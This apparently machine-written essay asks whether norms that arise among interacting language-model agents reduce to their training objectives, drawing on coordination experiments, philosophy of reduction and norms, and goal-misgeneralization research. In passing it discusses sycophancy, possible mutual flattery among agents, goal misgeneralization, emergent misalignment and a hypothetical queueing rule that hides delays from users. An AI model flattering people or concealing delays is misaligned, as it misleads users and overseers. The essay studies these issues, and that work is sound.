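# Whether Norms That Arise Among Interacting AI Agents Reduce to Their Training Objectives

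## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often work as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and meet other agents as they do. A group of agents that interacts for long enough can develop shared habits that no developer wrote down. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a simple case. In it, 24 copies of one model, all given the same instructions, played a game in random pairs. Each agent named a letter from a list of ten, and both scored points if their letters matched. Within a run, the whole group ended up on a single letter. Other runs with the same starting conditions ended on other letters.

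Training alone doesn't seem to explain which letter won, because the copies had the same training in every run and the winner still changed. Pure chance doesn't explain it either, because some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed from model to model. When the experimenters offered the full alphabet, the group settled on "A" every time, because single agents overwhelmingly picked "A" before they had met any others. So one small game produces a result that looks like the model's own preference, and another that such a preference doesn't seem to fully explain. The same question arises for more important rules, such as whether agents share resources or punish a cheat.

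### Five things a norm might come from

People who trace a norm to "training" may have quite different things in mind, and some of what they have in mind is not training at all. There are five candidates:

1. The intended objective is what the developers wanted the model to do or value, such as giving honest and useful answers.
2. The training objective is the quantity that training in fact optimised. In pre-training, when a model learns from a vast body of text, this is prediction loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next piece of text. In later fine-tuning it is often a reward score that reflects which answers human raters prefer.
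3. Dispositions are what training leaves behind: stable tendencies of one trained model to act in a certain way in a certain context. Picking "A" from the alphabet is a disposition.
4. The training text is the writing from which the model learned, with all the human customs it records.
5. The prompt is the text an agent reads before it acts, including any instructions and payoffs.

The intended objective and the training objective differ in the case of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Developers don't want sycophancy, but Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, note that researchers have identified reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer, as one of its causes. If a group of sycophantic agents developed a norm of mutual flattery, the norm might trace back to the training objective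 while conflicting with the intended one.

The training text is separate from the training objective. Two models could minimise the same prediction loss on different texts and develop different habits. Anagnou and Salge make a similar point about conformity, arguing that a model would respond differently if the people who wrote its training text had had different experiences.

Prompts and dispositions are harder to separate. In the letter game, the experimenters wrote the payoffs into the prompt and told agents to maximise their points, which explains why the agents tried to match. Anagnou and Salge call this a context-level stake. A stake is something an agent acts as if it cares about, so that others can influence the agent by affecting that thing. A context-level stake lasts only as long as the relevant text is in the model's context. By contrast, suppose an agent that buys supplies for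 a firm is told by its owner to "get a good deal", but also tends to help whoever it deals with, including the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned points to either aim, so how it trades one off against the other depends largely on its training. Similarly, if an experimenter's prompt says only "you are in a Japanese listening bar" and the agents become quiet, their quietness comes from what the model learned earlier.

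If one word covers all five, the question has no answer, because the answer for the letter game is different for each. Presumably nobody at the AI companies intended a favourite letter. The payoffs explain why the agents converged, but not why they converged on that letter, since the payoffs are the same for all ten. A disposition may make some letters more likely to win, and the training text may explain why. One person can say the winning letter was "just training", another can deny it, and both can be right if they mean different items on the list. The claim can also be read in a way that makes it trivially true. Every word an agent produces depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, so every possible norm "comes from training" and no experiment could show otherwise.

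The distinction also matters in practice. A developer can quickly rewrite a payoff, but changing a habit the model absorbed from its training text may require retraining the model. An outcome that depended on the order in which the agents met might differ on the next run.

### Populations and their histories

None of the five candidates refers to other agents. If interaction adds anything, that addition must come from the population and its history.

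A population is a set of AI agents that can affect one another, whether they are copies of one model or of several. Anagnou and Salge measure this effect as the flow of information from one agent's actions to another's, and they count potential influence even where none occurred. By that standard, some well-known "social" experiments on LLMs contain no population. In one design, which adapts Solomon Asch's conformity studies on people, the experimenter shows a model a dialogue in which several participants give the same wrong answer, then asks for the model's own. Those participants are lines of text, so they cannot react to anything the model does.

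A social history is the sequence of interactions a population has gone through, plus any memory or records it left. It is not obvious where AI agents would store such a history, since their weights usually stay fixed while they interact. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), the agents change only through their prompts, their retained interaction histories and sampling. Sampling is the random draw by which a model picks each next piece of text from a set of probabilities, so identical copies with identical prompts can make different first moves. The text from these interactions is then fed back to the agents.

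The simplest carrier is the context, meaning the text the model currently has in view. Each prompt in the letter game listed the agent's last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points, and nothing else carried over. Soon no agent has any record of the opening choices, but those choices can still affect play because they influenced later rounds, which in turn influenced the rounds now in memory.

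Agents that run for longer keep memory files. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated world of fifty agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Each agent had a fixed prompt describing its persona and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents also had a public feed and group workspaces. These shared records are another kind of carrier, which an agent can read without having interacted with whoever wrote them.

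Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents in twenty donor-recipient pairs. A transplanted memory moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way toward the donor's, and swapping the persona prompts moved it almost as far. This is good evidence that text alone can carry an agent's history, but weaker evidence that the history owes nothing to training. Each agent chose what to write down, and that choice reflects a disposition that training may have shaped.

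Agents' social history can be clearly separated from their training only while their weights stay fixed. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together and each one's actions change the others' rewards, so their social history shapes their weights.

### Convention and social norm

Researchers do not agree on what a norm is. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team behind the letter game, mentions two influential reviews, "The Evolution of Norms" and "The Evolution of Social Norms", whose bibliographies share no entries. Even so, two philosophical accounts are the natural place to start.

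David Lewis published his account of convention in the book *Convention* in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. The account begins with coordination problems. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and don't care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. There are two good outcomes, and the payoffs don't favour either.

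For Lewis, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and everyone prefers general conformity so long as at least all but one conform. A further clause captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. There must be some alternative regularity, incompatible with the actual one, that everyone would have preferred on the same terms. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up. (Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.)

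The common-knowledge requirement is hard to apply to AI agents. Nobody told the agents in the letter game that they belonged to a population, so they could hardly have known what the population knew. The philosopher Tyler Burge raised a related objection in 1975. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that no language other than their own is possible. Burge argued that their language is still a convention, because its arbitrariness lies in the "logic of the situation" rather than in what anyone believes. That seems right, and it gives a usable definition of a convention as a shared solution to a coordination problem that had at least one other workable solution, whether or not anyone involved realises it.

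Arbitrariness may also come in degrees. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor proposed an information-theoretic measure of it that depends on how likely each solution was to emerge. If such a measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then ten letters that were equally likely to win would score log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a letter that always won would score zero. The full-alphabet game would score zero, and the ten-letter game would score between zero and 3.3 bits.

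In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations where people's interests partly conflict. Her model case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who cares only about the money should defect whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated last. Two such players each do best by matching the other's choice, so the norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

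This new ranking depends on expectations. On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, possibly with sanctions if they don't. In her scheme, traffic rules are conventions rather than social norms, because drivers already have a self-interested reason to keep to the side that everyone else uses.

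Both accounts require sophisticated reasoning about other minds. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that the layers of mutual knowledge Lewis requires are hard even for adults, and that Bicchieri's account requires attributing beliefs to others, which most developmental psychologists think children can't do until about four and a half. Bicchieri can partly answer this objection because she treats beliefs as dispositions that show when expectations fail, not necessarily as conscious thoughts. Even so, to apply her definition to a group of LLMs, we would first have to establish what an LLM believes about what other LLMs believe, which is harder than deciding whether their norms reduce to their training objectives.

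### A definition that looks at behaviour

Biologists and philosophers who study animals ran into the same obstacle earlier. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by defining a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when individuals stick to it because of how others react to conformity and deviation. The reaction might be punishment or praise, but it need not be deliberate. For example, neighbours might start to avoid a deviant merely because it confuses them.

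Bicchieri had warned against purely behavioural definitions because they cannot be used to distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the collective habit of brushing teeth in the morning. Andrews and colleagues' definition avoids this problem, because people would brush their teeth whatever their neighbours did. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat any cricket that strays, and Andrews and colleagues accept that the marching qualifies under their definition. They made it deliberately permissive to avoid ruling out mechanisms before anyone has looked for them.

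Anagnou and Salge adapt this definition to AI and make it stricter. They define a norm as a regularity that is socially maintained and is one of several possible equilibria, so similar communities in similar conditions could settle on different regularities. They break social maintenance down into parts an experimenter can check: agents can affect one another in both directions, have a stake in something, and can affect each other's stakes.

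A group can behave uniformly without having a norm. Suppose every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the only waterhole. Each would drink there even if it had never met another of its kind, and punishment is unnecessary because there is nowhere else to drink. Driving on the left in Britain, however, is a norm. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, and anyone who drives on the right risks a collision or being stopped by the police. Driving on the right would work just as well, as it does in France. Which side a country ended up with depended on historical precedent.

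Requiring several equilibria also excludes some thoroughly social patterns. High-frequency trading firms, for example, compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. Each firm's speed hurts the others, so the pressure to be fast comes from other firms. But under continuous trading, this pressure drives firms in every market to trade as fast as current technology allows, and no group of firms settles on a slower custom.

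However, a rule can still count as a norm when outside constraints help shape it. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages. Under these contracts, a labourer pays the landowner with part of the harvest. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why such contracts are common, but almost everyone within a village used the same shares, and the shares differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The environment narrowed the options, and villagers settled on one by local custom. Training could similarly rule out most rules for AI agents and leave a few for the population to choose among.

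By this definition, the letter game produces a norm, although Anagnou and Salge consider it a weak case of multiple equilibria because the populations favor certain letters so strongly. They also point out that the experimenters supplied the stake, in the form of points. The definition requires only that agents have a stake that others can affect, whether that stake came from the prompt, fine-tuning or the training text. A population can therefore have a norm even if the norm's origin is still unsettled.

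## What it would mean for a norm to reduce to an objective

Suppose twelve copies of one model share a server that can run only one job at a time. Each agent has jobs to finish, and nobody has told them how to share. After a few weeks, they run jobs in the order the requests arrived. If an agent jumps the queue, the others stop helping it until it goes back to waiting. In a second run with the same model, prompts and server, the agents instead come to run the shortest job first. Both rules count as norms because the agents' reactions keep each in place and either could have arisen. This hypothetical case resembles the letter game, in which groups with the same starting conditions also reached different outcomes.

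Whether the first-come rule reduces to the training objective depends on what "reduce" means, and philosophers use the word for several relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, most of them rest on the idea that if x reduces to y, then x is nothing "over and above" y. This doesn't make x unreal. People who think heat reduces to the motion of molecules still believe in heat, whereas chemists stopped believing in phlogiston once they had the oxygen theory of combustion. Similarly, if the first-come rule reduced to the training objective, the agents' queue would still exist.

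### Deriving the norm from the objective

In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws and bridge laws that connect the two vocabularies. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the textbook version, in which every concept F in the higher-level theory needs a matching concept P in the lower-level one, so that anything is F if and only if it is P, or ∀x (Fx ⇔ Px).

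For the queue, the bridge law would have to be something like "a population follows the first-come rule if and only if its members' training objective has property P". This fails in both directions. The two runs had the same objective but ended with different rules, so no property of the objective is enough to produce the first-come rule. Agents with a quite different objective could also have formed a first-come queue, so it's hard to see what single property the rule would require.

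The second problem is multiple realisability. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that many different physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level state in sciences such as psychology. If pain is one kind of process in a human and another in an octopus, no single physical property corresponds to pain. Reductionists have two standard replies. They can match pain to a long disjunction (this process, or that one, or another), or they can follow Jaegwon Kim and reduce it locally, with one bridge law for human pain and another for octopus pain.

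Neither reply helps with the two runs, because both replies address cases where many bases give rise to one higher-level property, and here one objective gave rise to two norms. The runs fall into the same category however finely a reductionist sorts the objectives. This reduction is therefore harder than the one Fodor attacked, since hardly anyone in that debate thinks two people in exactly the same physical state could differ in whether they are in pain.

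Once training is over, the objective plays no part in what the agents do. Nothing calculates a loss or a reward while they queue, and what each agent writes next depends on its weights, its context and the sampling draw. A derivation of the norm would therefore start from the weights and would not use the objective. A reductionist might reply that every derivation needs starting conditions, and that we could add a population's history to its training objective just as physicists add a falling stone's starting position to Newton's laws. The analogy fails because Newton's laws apply to the stone throughout its fall.

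Kim's own model, functional reduction, looks more promising. It defines a property by the job it does, then identifies what does that job in a particular system. The first-come rule's job is to make agents respond to a queue-jump in a way that makes further queue-jumps less likely. In this population, the agents' dispositions to withhold help do that job, together with any notes they keep about who jumped. So the norm may well reduce to those dispositions and records. The training objective helped to produce the dispositions, but it does not itself do the rule's job.

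### What the norm depends on

A weaker relation, supervenience, is easier to establish. Social properties supervene on individual ones if the social properties cannot change without a change in the individuals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, a football club can't turn into a golf club while its members' beliefs and relations all stay the same. For AI agents, the corresponding claim is that two populations cannot differ in their norms unless they also differ in their agents, interaction structure or history. The history has to include the results of random sampling, since two populations that match in every other respect could still develop different norms.

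If this claim were false, two populations could match in every agent, message and record and still have different norms, which would be very strange. But most philosophers think supervenience is too weak to amount to reduction, since a thing can depend completely on something else and still be something over and above it. They do generally treat supervenience as necessary for reduction. So if the first-come rule reduced to the objective, any two populations with the same objective would have the same rule. The two runs had the same objective and different rules, so the rule doesn't reduce to the objective, even though it supervenes on a wider base that includes the objective's effects.

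One such pair of runs is enough. The ten-letter version of the letter game provided real pairs, but the full-alphabet version didn't, because every group settled on "A". So the argument works for some norms and not for others. It also depends on how finely we describe the norm. Both server populations developed some orderly way of taking turns, and perhaps every population of this model would. If so, the two runs are no evidence against the claim that the objective fixes turn-taking, though they still show that it doesn't fix who goes first.

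### Weak and strong emergence

People often call norms like these "emergent". *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a kind of emergence without the mystery that word can suggest. A system's microdynamic is the rule that determines how its parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, working through the steps one after another. External conditions include the starting state and, if the system involves chance, each chance event.

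Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on its grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell stays alive only if it had two or three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes. But the R pentomino, which has five cells, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide across the grid. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

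In a population of language models, the microdynamic is the process in which each agent's weights turn its context into text, which then enters other agents' contexts. If we can find out which queueing rule will win only by running that process with a particular series of sampling draws, the rule is weakly emergent. The letter "A" probably isn't, since the individual agents' preferences already gave a good idea of the result. A norm can surprise its developers without being weakly emergent, because under Bedau's definition a shortcut for predicting it rules out weak emergence even if nobody has found the shortcut.

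Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. Bedau uses the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's definition, in which a strongly emergent property depends on a thing's parts but also influences them directly, in a way that their own activity doesn't explain. Bedau calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders kept citing the same scientific papers from about twenty-five years earlier.

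One can deny that a norm reduces to a training objective without appealing to strong emergence. Two games of chess can follow the same rules and end differently because the players made different moves. The server populations likewise differ because each agent's messages affect what the others do next. A group-level pattern can still influence the group's members through ordinary interactions. For example, a newcomer to the first-come population will soon learn to wait, because individual agents stop helping it when it doesn't.

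### Whether a norm can cause anything

Kim's exclusion argument seems to threaten even this modest kind of influence. Suppose the newcomer waited its turn. The exact states of the other twelve agents, including every note and message, were enough to make it wait. The norm supervenes on those states but isn't identical to them. By Kim's exclusion principle, if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can also cause that effect. So the norm would have no effect, and it would be false to say that the newcomer waited because of the norm.

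List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from making the difference to it. They use Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but it seems wrong to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. On their account, F makes a difference to G if, in relevantly similar situations, G happens whenever F is present and doesn't happen when F is absent. By this test, the target's being red made the difference to the pecking, and its particular shade didn't.

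We can apply the same test to the newcomer. It would presumably still have waited if the agents had worded their notes differently, or if a different agent had refused to help, but it wouldn't have waited without the norm. In that case the norm made the difference, rather than the exact arrangement of notes. If instead the newcomer waited only because one message contained the word "please", and would otherwise have ignored the norm, then the message would be the cause. Which of these is true is an empirical question, and List and Menzies think the same goes for higher-level causes in general.

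Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, found a problem with their test. Suppose the experimenters have only two disks, one crimson and one blue, and show the pigeon the crimson one. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. So crimson now passes the test, although the exact shade matters no more than before. Jäger proposes asking what would happen if the disk were a different shade of red, even if no such disk was available. His account keeps a version of the exclusion principle and still allows higher-level causes. With AI agents, an experimenter could make this comparison directly by rewording all the notes, leaving the rule in force, and checking whether newcomers still wait.

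Neither view supports tracing the norm to the training objective. On Kim's view, the real causes are the exact states of the agents at the time, which don't include the objective. For List and Menzies, the objective made the difference to the first-come rule only if populations with that objective reliably end up with that rule, and the second run shows that they don't.

### Individuals and societies

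Social scientists have argued about a similar reduction for more than a century. Methodological individualism, which Max Weber introduced as a rule for the social sciences, holds that we should explain social phenomena by showing how they result from what individuals do. J. W. N. Watkins defended a strong version in the 1950s. He accepted that economists might explain inflation by pointing to full employment, but he called this a "half-way" explanation and said a "rock-bottom" one would deduce inflation from statements about individuals.

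Even Watkins's rock bottom included much besides people's inner makeup. *Methodological individualism reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968) quotes a passage in which he traces social events to individuals and "their dispositions, situations, beliefs, and physical resources and environment". A follower of Watkins could explain the queue through the agents' dispositions, what each one saw, and the fact that the server ran one job at a time. An explanation based only on the agents' training would leave out most of this.

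The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* describes an example from Friedrich Hayek, another individualist, that shows why the situation matters. Someone walks through a wood by the easiest route and tramples the undergrowth a little, which makes that route slightly easier for the next person. Eventually a path forms, although nobody planned one. Everyone had the same disposition to take the easiest route, but that disposition alone doesn't determine where the path will run, because which route is easiest depends on where others have already walked.

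Keith Sawyer accepts that societies consist of nothing but individuals but denies that social theories reduce to theories about individuals. Following Fodor, he argues that "being a church" can take so many forms in different cultures that no single description of individuals matches it. In *Rescuing ontological individualism*, Guala (2022) says this position attracts many individualists because supervenience lets them hold that individuals fix all the social facts without claiming that individual-level explanations are always adequate.

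Brian Epstein rejects the claim, which Sawyer accepts, that facts about individuals exhaustively determine social facts. Epstein's *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) argues that the claim fails unless we weaken it so far that it adds nothing to physicalism. His *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (2014) distinguishes two ways in which people might build the social world. Facts about people might ground a social fact, or people might anchor it by setting up the conditions that something must meet to count as, for example, a dollar bill. The fact that a particular government bureau issued a piece of paper grounds the fact that it is a dollar bill. People's acceptance of the system is the anchor, since it is why the bureau's issuing a bill matters.

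The queue depends on both the server's log and the agents' reactions. Agent 7 is next because the log shows that its request came in first. If a clock fault had changed the logged order, a different agent would be next, even if nothing about any agent had changed. The agents' reactions give the log its authority. So an account of the norm can perhaps cover only the agents and their interactions, but an account of who is breaking it has to include the log.

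### Whether culture reduces to genetic fitness

Watkins's rock bottom may also have a deeper explanation. The entry on methodological individualism discusses data suggesting that step-parents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. The parents' conscious motives, such as anger and frustration, don't explain the difference, since nearly every parent has them. An evolutionary explanation might, if natural selection made people more inhibited about harming their own offspring. Someone could similarly argue that we should look past agents' dispositions to the training that produced them.

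That argument closely resembles an older one about human culture. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, and he and Charles Lumsden developed the idea mathematically in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981). On their view, natural selection has given people inherited biases that make some customs easier to adopt than others, and culture can vary only as far as these biases allow. For example, people tend not to be sexually attracted to those they grew up with, which helps explain why incest taboos are so widespread.

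Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied that culture is a second system of inheritance with its own dynamics. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) they pointed out that people learn from teachers, leaders and friends as well as from their parents, so a custom can spread even if those who follow it have fewer children. Having small families may have spread this way, because people who delay having children to study are more likely to become teachers or managers, whom others imitate. Culture can also affect which genes spread. After some societies took up dairy farming, genes that let adults digest milk became more common in them.

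In this comparison, fitness corresponds to the training objective, inherited biases to dispositions, and customs to norms. Someone who takes Boyd and Richerson's side can agree that training rules out many norms and makes others likely, and still hold that a population's history partly determines which norms arise.

The most important limit of the comparison is that natural selection never stops, while a language model's training usually ends before the agents meet. If a custom greatly reduces the number of surviving children, selection will act against the people who follow it, and perhaps eventually against the biases that make them follow it. But if agents develop a norm that would have scored very badly during training, nothing in the training process corrects them. Developers might retrain the model or shut the agents down, but they would be responding to what they want, which is the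 intended objective. Wilson's leash is therefore a misleading image for agents with fixed weights, which training shaped but no longer restrains. The comparison works better where training continues during interaction, as in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

In another respect, training shapes norms more than genes do. Children must learn how to queue from the people around them, but a language model has already read many descriptions of queues before it meets another agent. Learning the customs in its training text helped lower its prediction loss. If a group of agents then forms a queue, we can't assume that their interactions created the custom, as we might with children who had never seen a queue.

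### What goes into a norm

We can write all this as a rough formula:

norm = f(dispositions, interaction structure, history, chance)

The prompt is part of the interaction structure, since it determines what each agent sees and often sets the payoffs. History is what happened before we start observing, and chance covers random events after that, such as sampling draws or which agents meet. A new population has no history, so more depends on chance.

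Dispositions have causes of their own:

dispositions = g(training objective, training text, other features of training)

A model's dispositions depend not only on its training objective but also on its design, its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Models with the same objective can therefore end up with different dispositions. Even if the objective fixed every disposition exactly, the norm would still depend on other things as well.

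A norm reduces to the objective, then, if changing anything else in these two formulas would leave the norm as it was. That is a very strong condition, and most norms probably don't meet it. It is more useful to ask how much the objective leaves undetermined. Suppose we run the server population many times, and 70% of the runs end with the first-come rule and 30% with shortest-job-first. The entropy of the outcome is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two rules. In this example, the model and its setting make first-come more likely but leave most of the choice to chance.

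Every run used the same weights, prompts and server, so 0.88 bits is the uncertainty about the norm that remains when all of those are fixed. The objective alone must leave at least as much uncertainty on average, because it is only one of the things that shaped the weights. Even a result of zero wouldn't show that the objective was responsible for the norm, since the prompt or the training text might have been.

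### Prediction, causation and justification

Saying that a norm is "just the training objective" might mean that anyone who knew the objective could predict the norm. It might mean that the objective caused the norm, so a different objective would have led to a different norm. Or it might mean that any reasons to follow the norm are just the reasons for having that objective.

We can sometimes predict a norm from an objective that did not cause it. Suppose every model with a certain objective also happened to learn from text full of British queues. We could predict from the objective that the agents would queue, although the text was responsible. An objective can also help cause a norm that we could not predict from it. The objective might have given the agents a disposition they needed to form any queue at all, which would make it one of the causes of their first-come rule. But we might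 still be unable to predict that they would adopt that rule rather than shortest-job-first.

Neither kind of reduction settles whether anyone *ought* to follow the norm. Suppose an engineer has a complete record of how the first-come rule arose, from the first step of training to the latest message. Then a hospital's job arrives, with a patient waiting for the result. The engineer might be able to use the record to predict whether the other agents will let the job go first, but not to determine whether they should. That depends on things like how much harm a delay would cause and what the server's other users have agreed to.

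A norm's origin can make it look better or worse than it is. Mutual flattery among sycophantic agents might come straight from the training objective, but that would be no reason to keep it. The side of the road people drive on may be a historical accident, but drivers still have an excellent reason to keep to it. But origins can be useful as evidence. If the agents' queueing rule came from a reward that rose whenever users failed to notice a delay, the engineer would have good reason to check whether the rule was hiding delays from users. If it was, the objection to the rule would be that it hid delays, and that objection would be just as strong if the rule had arisen by chance.

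## From the training objective to one agent's dispositions

Before any queue formed on the hypothetical server, each agent already tended to stop helping others that pushed ahead. That tendency came from training, but how much of it the training objective determined is a separate question. A typical language model has two training objectives, one for each main stage of training, and each can be written on a single line.

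### The two formulas

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The quantity it lowers is the prediction loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

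Here θ is the model's weights, T is the number of tokens in the training text, and xₜ is the token at position t. The model assigns that token probability p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) given the tokens before it, and Σₜ adds up the results for every position. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Developers then fine-tune the model. They often begin with example conversations, using the same loss on this much smaller text. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and gets a score for each one. The usual aim is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model:

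J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ E[log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

In this formula, x is a prompt from the training set and y is the model's reply. The reward r(x, y) may come from a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the earlier model gave it. E means the average over the prompts and the model's own replies. The second average is zero if the model's replies to these prompts haven't changed and positive if they have, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that change.

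Neither formula has a term for other agents, let alone for conformity, fairness or loyalty to peers. These dispositions can still come from the training text, as queueing can, or from raters who prefer replies that seem fair. Anthropic's *persona selection model* argues that developers don't have to work to instil human-like behaviour in an AI assistant, and conformity may be one of the human habits a model picks up from text.

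Because of the penalty, even a model that maximised J perfectly would keep some of the earlier model's habits. For any two replies a and b to the same prompt, the best possible model π* satisfies

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] × exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / λ)

Suppose two agents need the last free slot on a server, and the earlier model gave up the slot nine times as often as it kept it. If both replies earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the fine-tuned model still gives up the slot nine times as often. If keeping the slot earns one point more and λ is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.2, so the model still gives up the slot about 55% of the time. If the earlier model had been equally likely to do either, the fine-tuned model would give up the slot about 12% of the time with the same rewards and λ. The formula includes the earlier model, but that model's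 habits came from pre-training and so depend on the text used there.

### Equal scores, different dispositions

Both formulas are averages over contexts that occur in training, so two models that behave identically in all of those contexts get identical scores, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe this as two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends partly on chance and partly on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its design makes easier to learn.

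In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably picked up most of those coins only because they were in its way.

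The intended objective and the training objective agreed here, since the developers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But the agent learned to run to the right, so its disposition matched neither objective. Running to the right had earned the same points as fetching the coin in every training level. To test whether the agent was instead heading for the wall beside the coin, Langosco and colleagues put in an end wall that it could pass through. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there.

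Shah and colleagues describe another experiment that comes closer to social behaviour. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Training had never rewarded imitation itself, but it had left the agent with a disposition to follow its companion.

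This doesn't mean that training picks dispositions at random. Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated training with different random numbers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of data makes it misaligned across a broad range of questions, though more on some than on others. They varied the learning schedule of one such fine-tuning to look for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example.

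Zhang and colleagues' failure counts against any version of the argument that assumes every disposition with the same score is equally available. Many such dispositions may exist in principle while training keeps arriving at the same one. But they tried only one narrow fine-tuning, so their failure doesn't show that the alternatives are out of reach in general.

However, it doesn't show that the objective determined the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning began, and they could use it to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. Much of the outcome therefore seems to have depended on what the model was like before the fine-tuning.

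Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how changing a model before fine-tuning affects the result. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had only been pre-trained, and trained each on documents discussing a different "model spec", a description of how a model should behave. Both specs called for the same preferences about cheese, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, in which an assistant says, for instance, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie.

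The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned. Both models were trained with the same kind of loss throughout, but the text differed.

### Which kinds of training carry over

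Developers care about this gap because they want good behaviour in situations that training never covered. *Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intended objective for its Claude models by describing the values and behaviour it wants from them. Anthropic admits in the same document that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect this objective.

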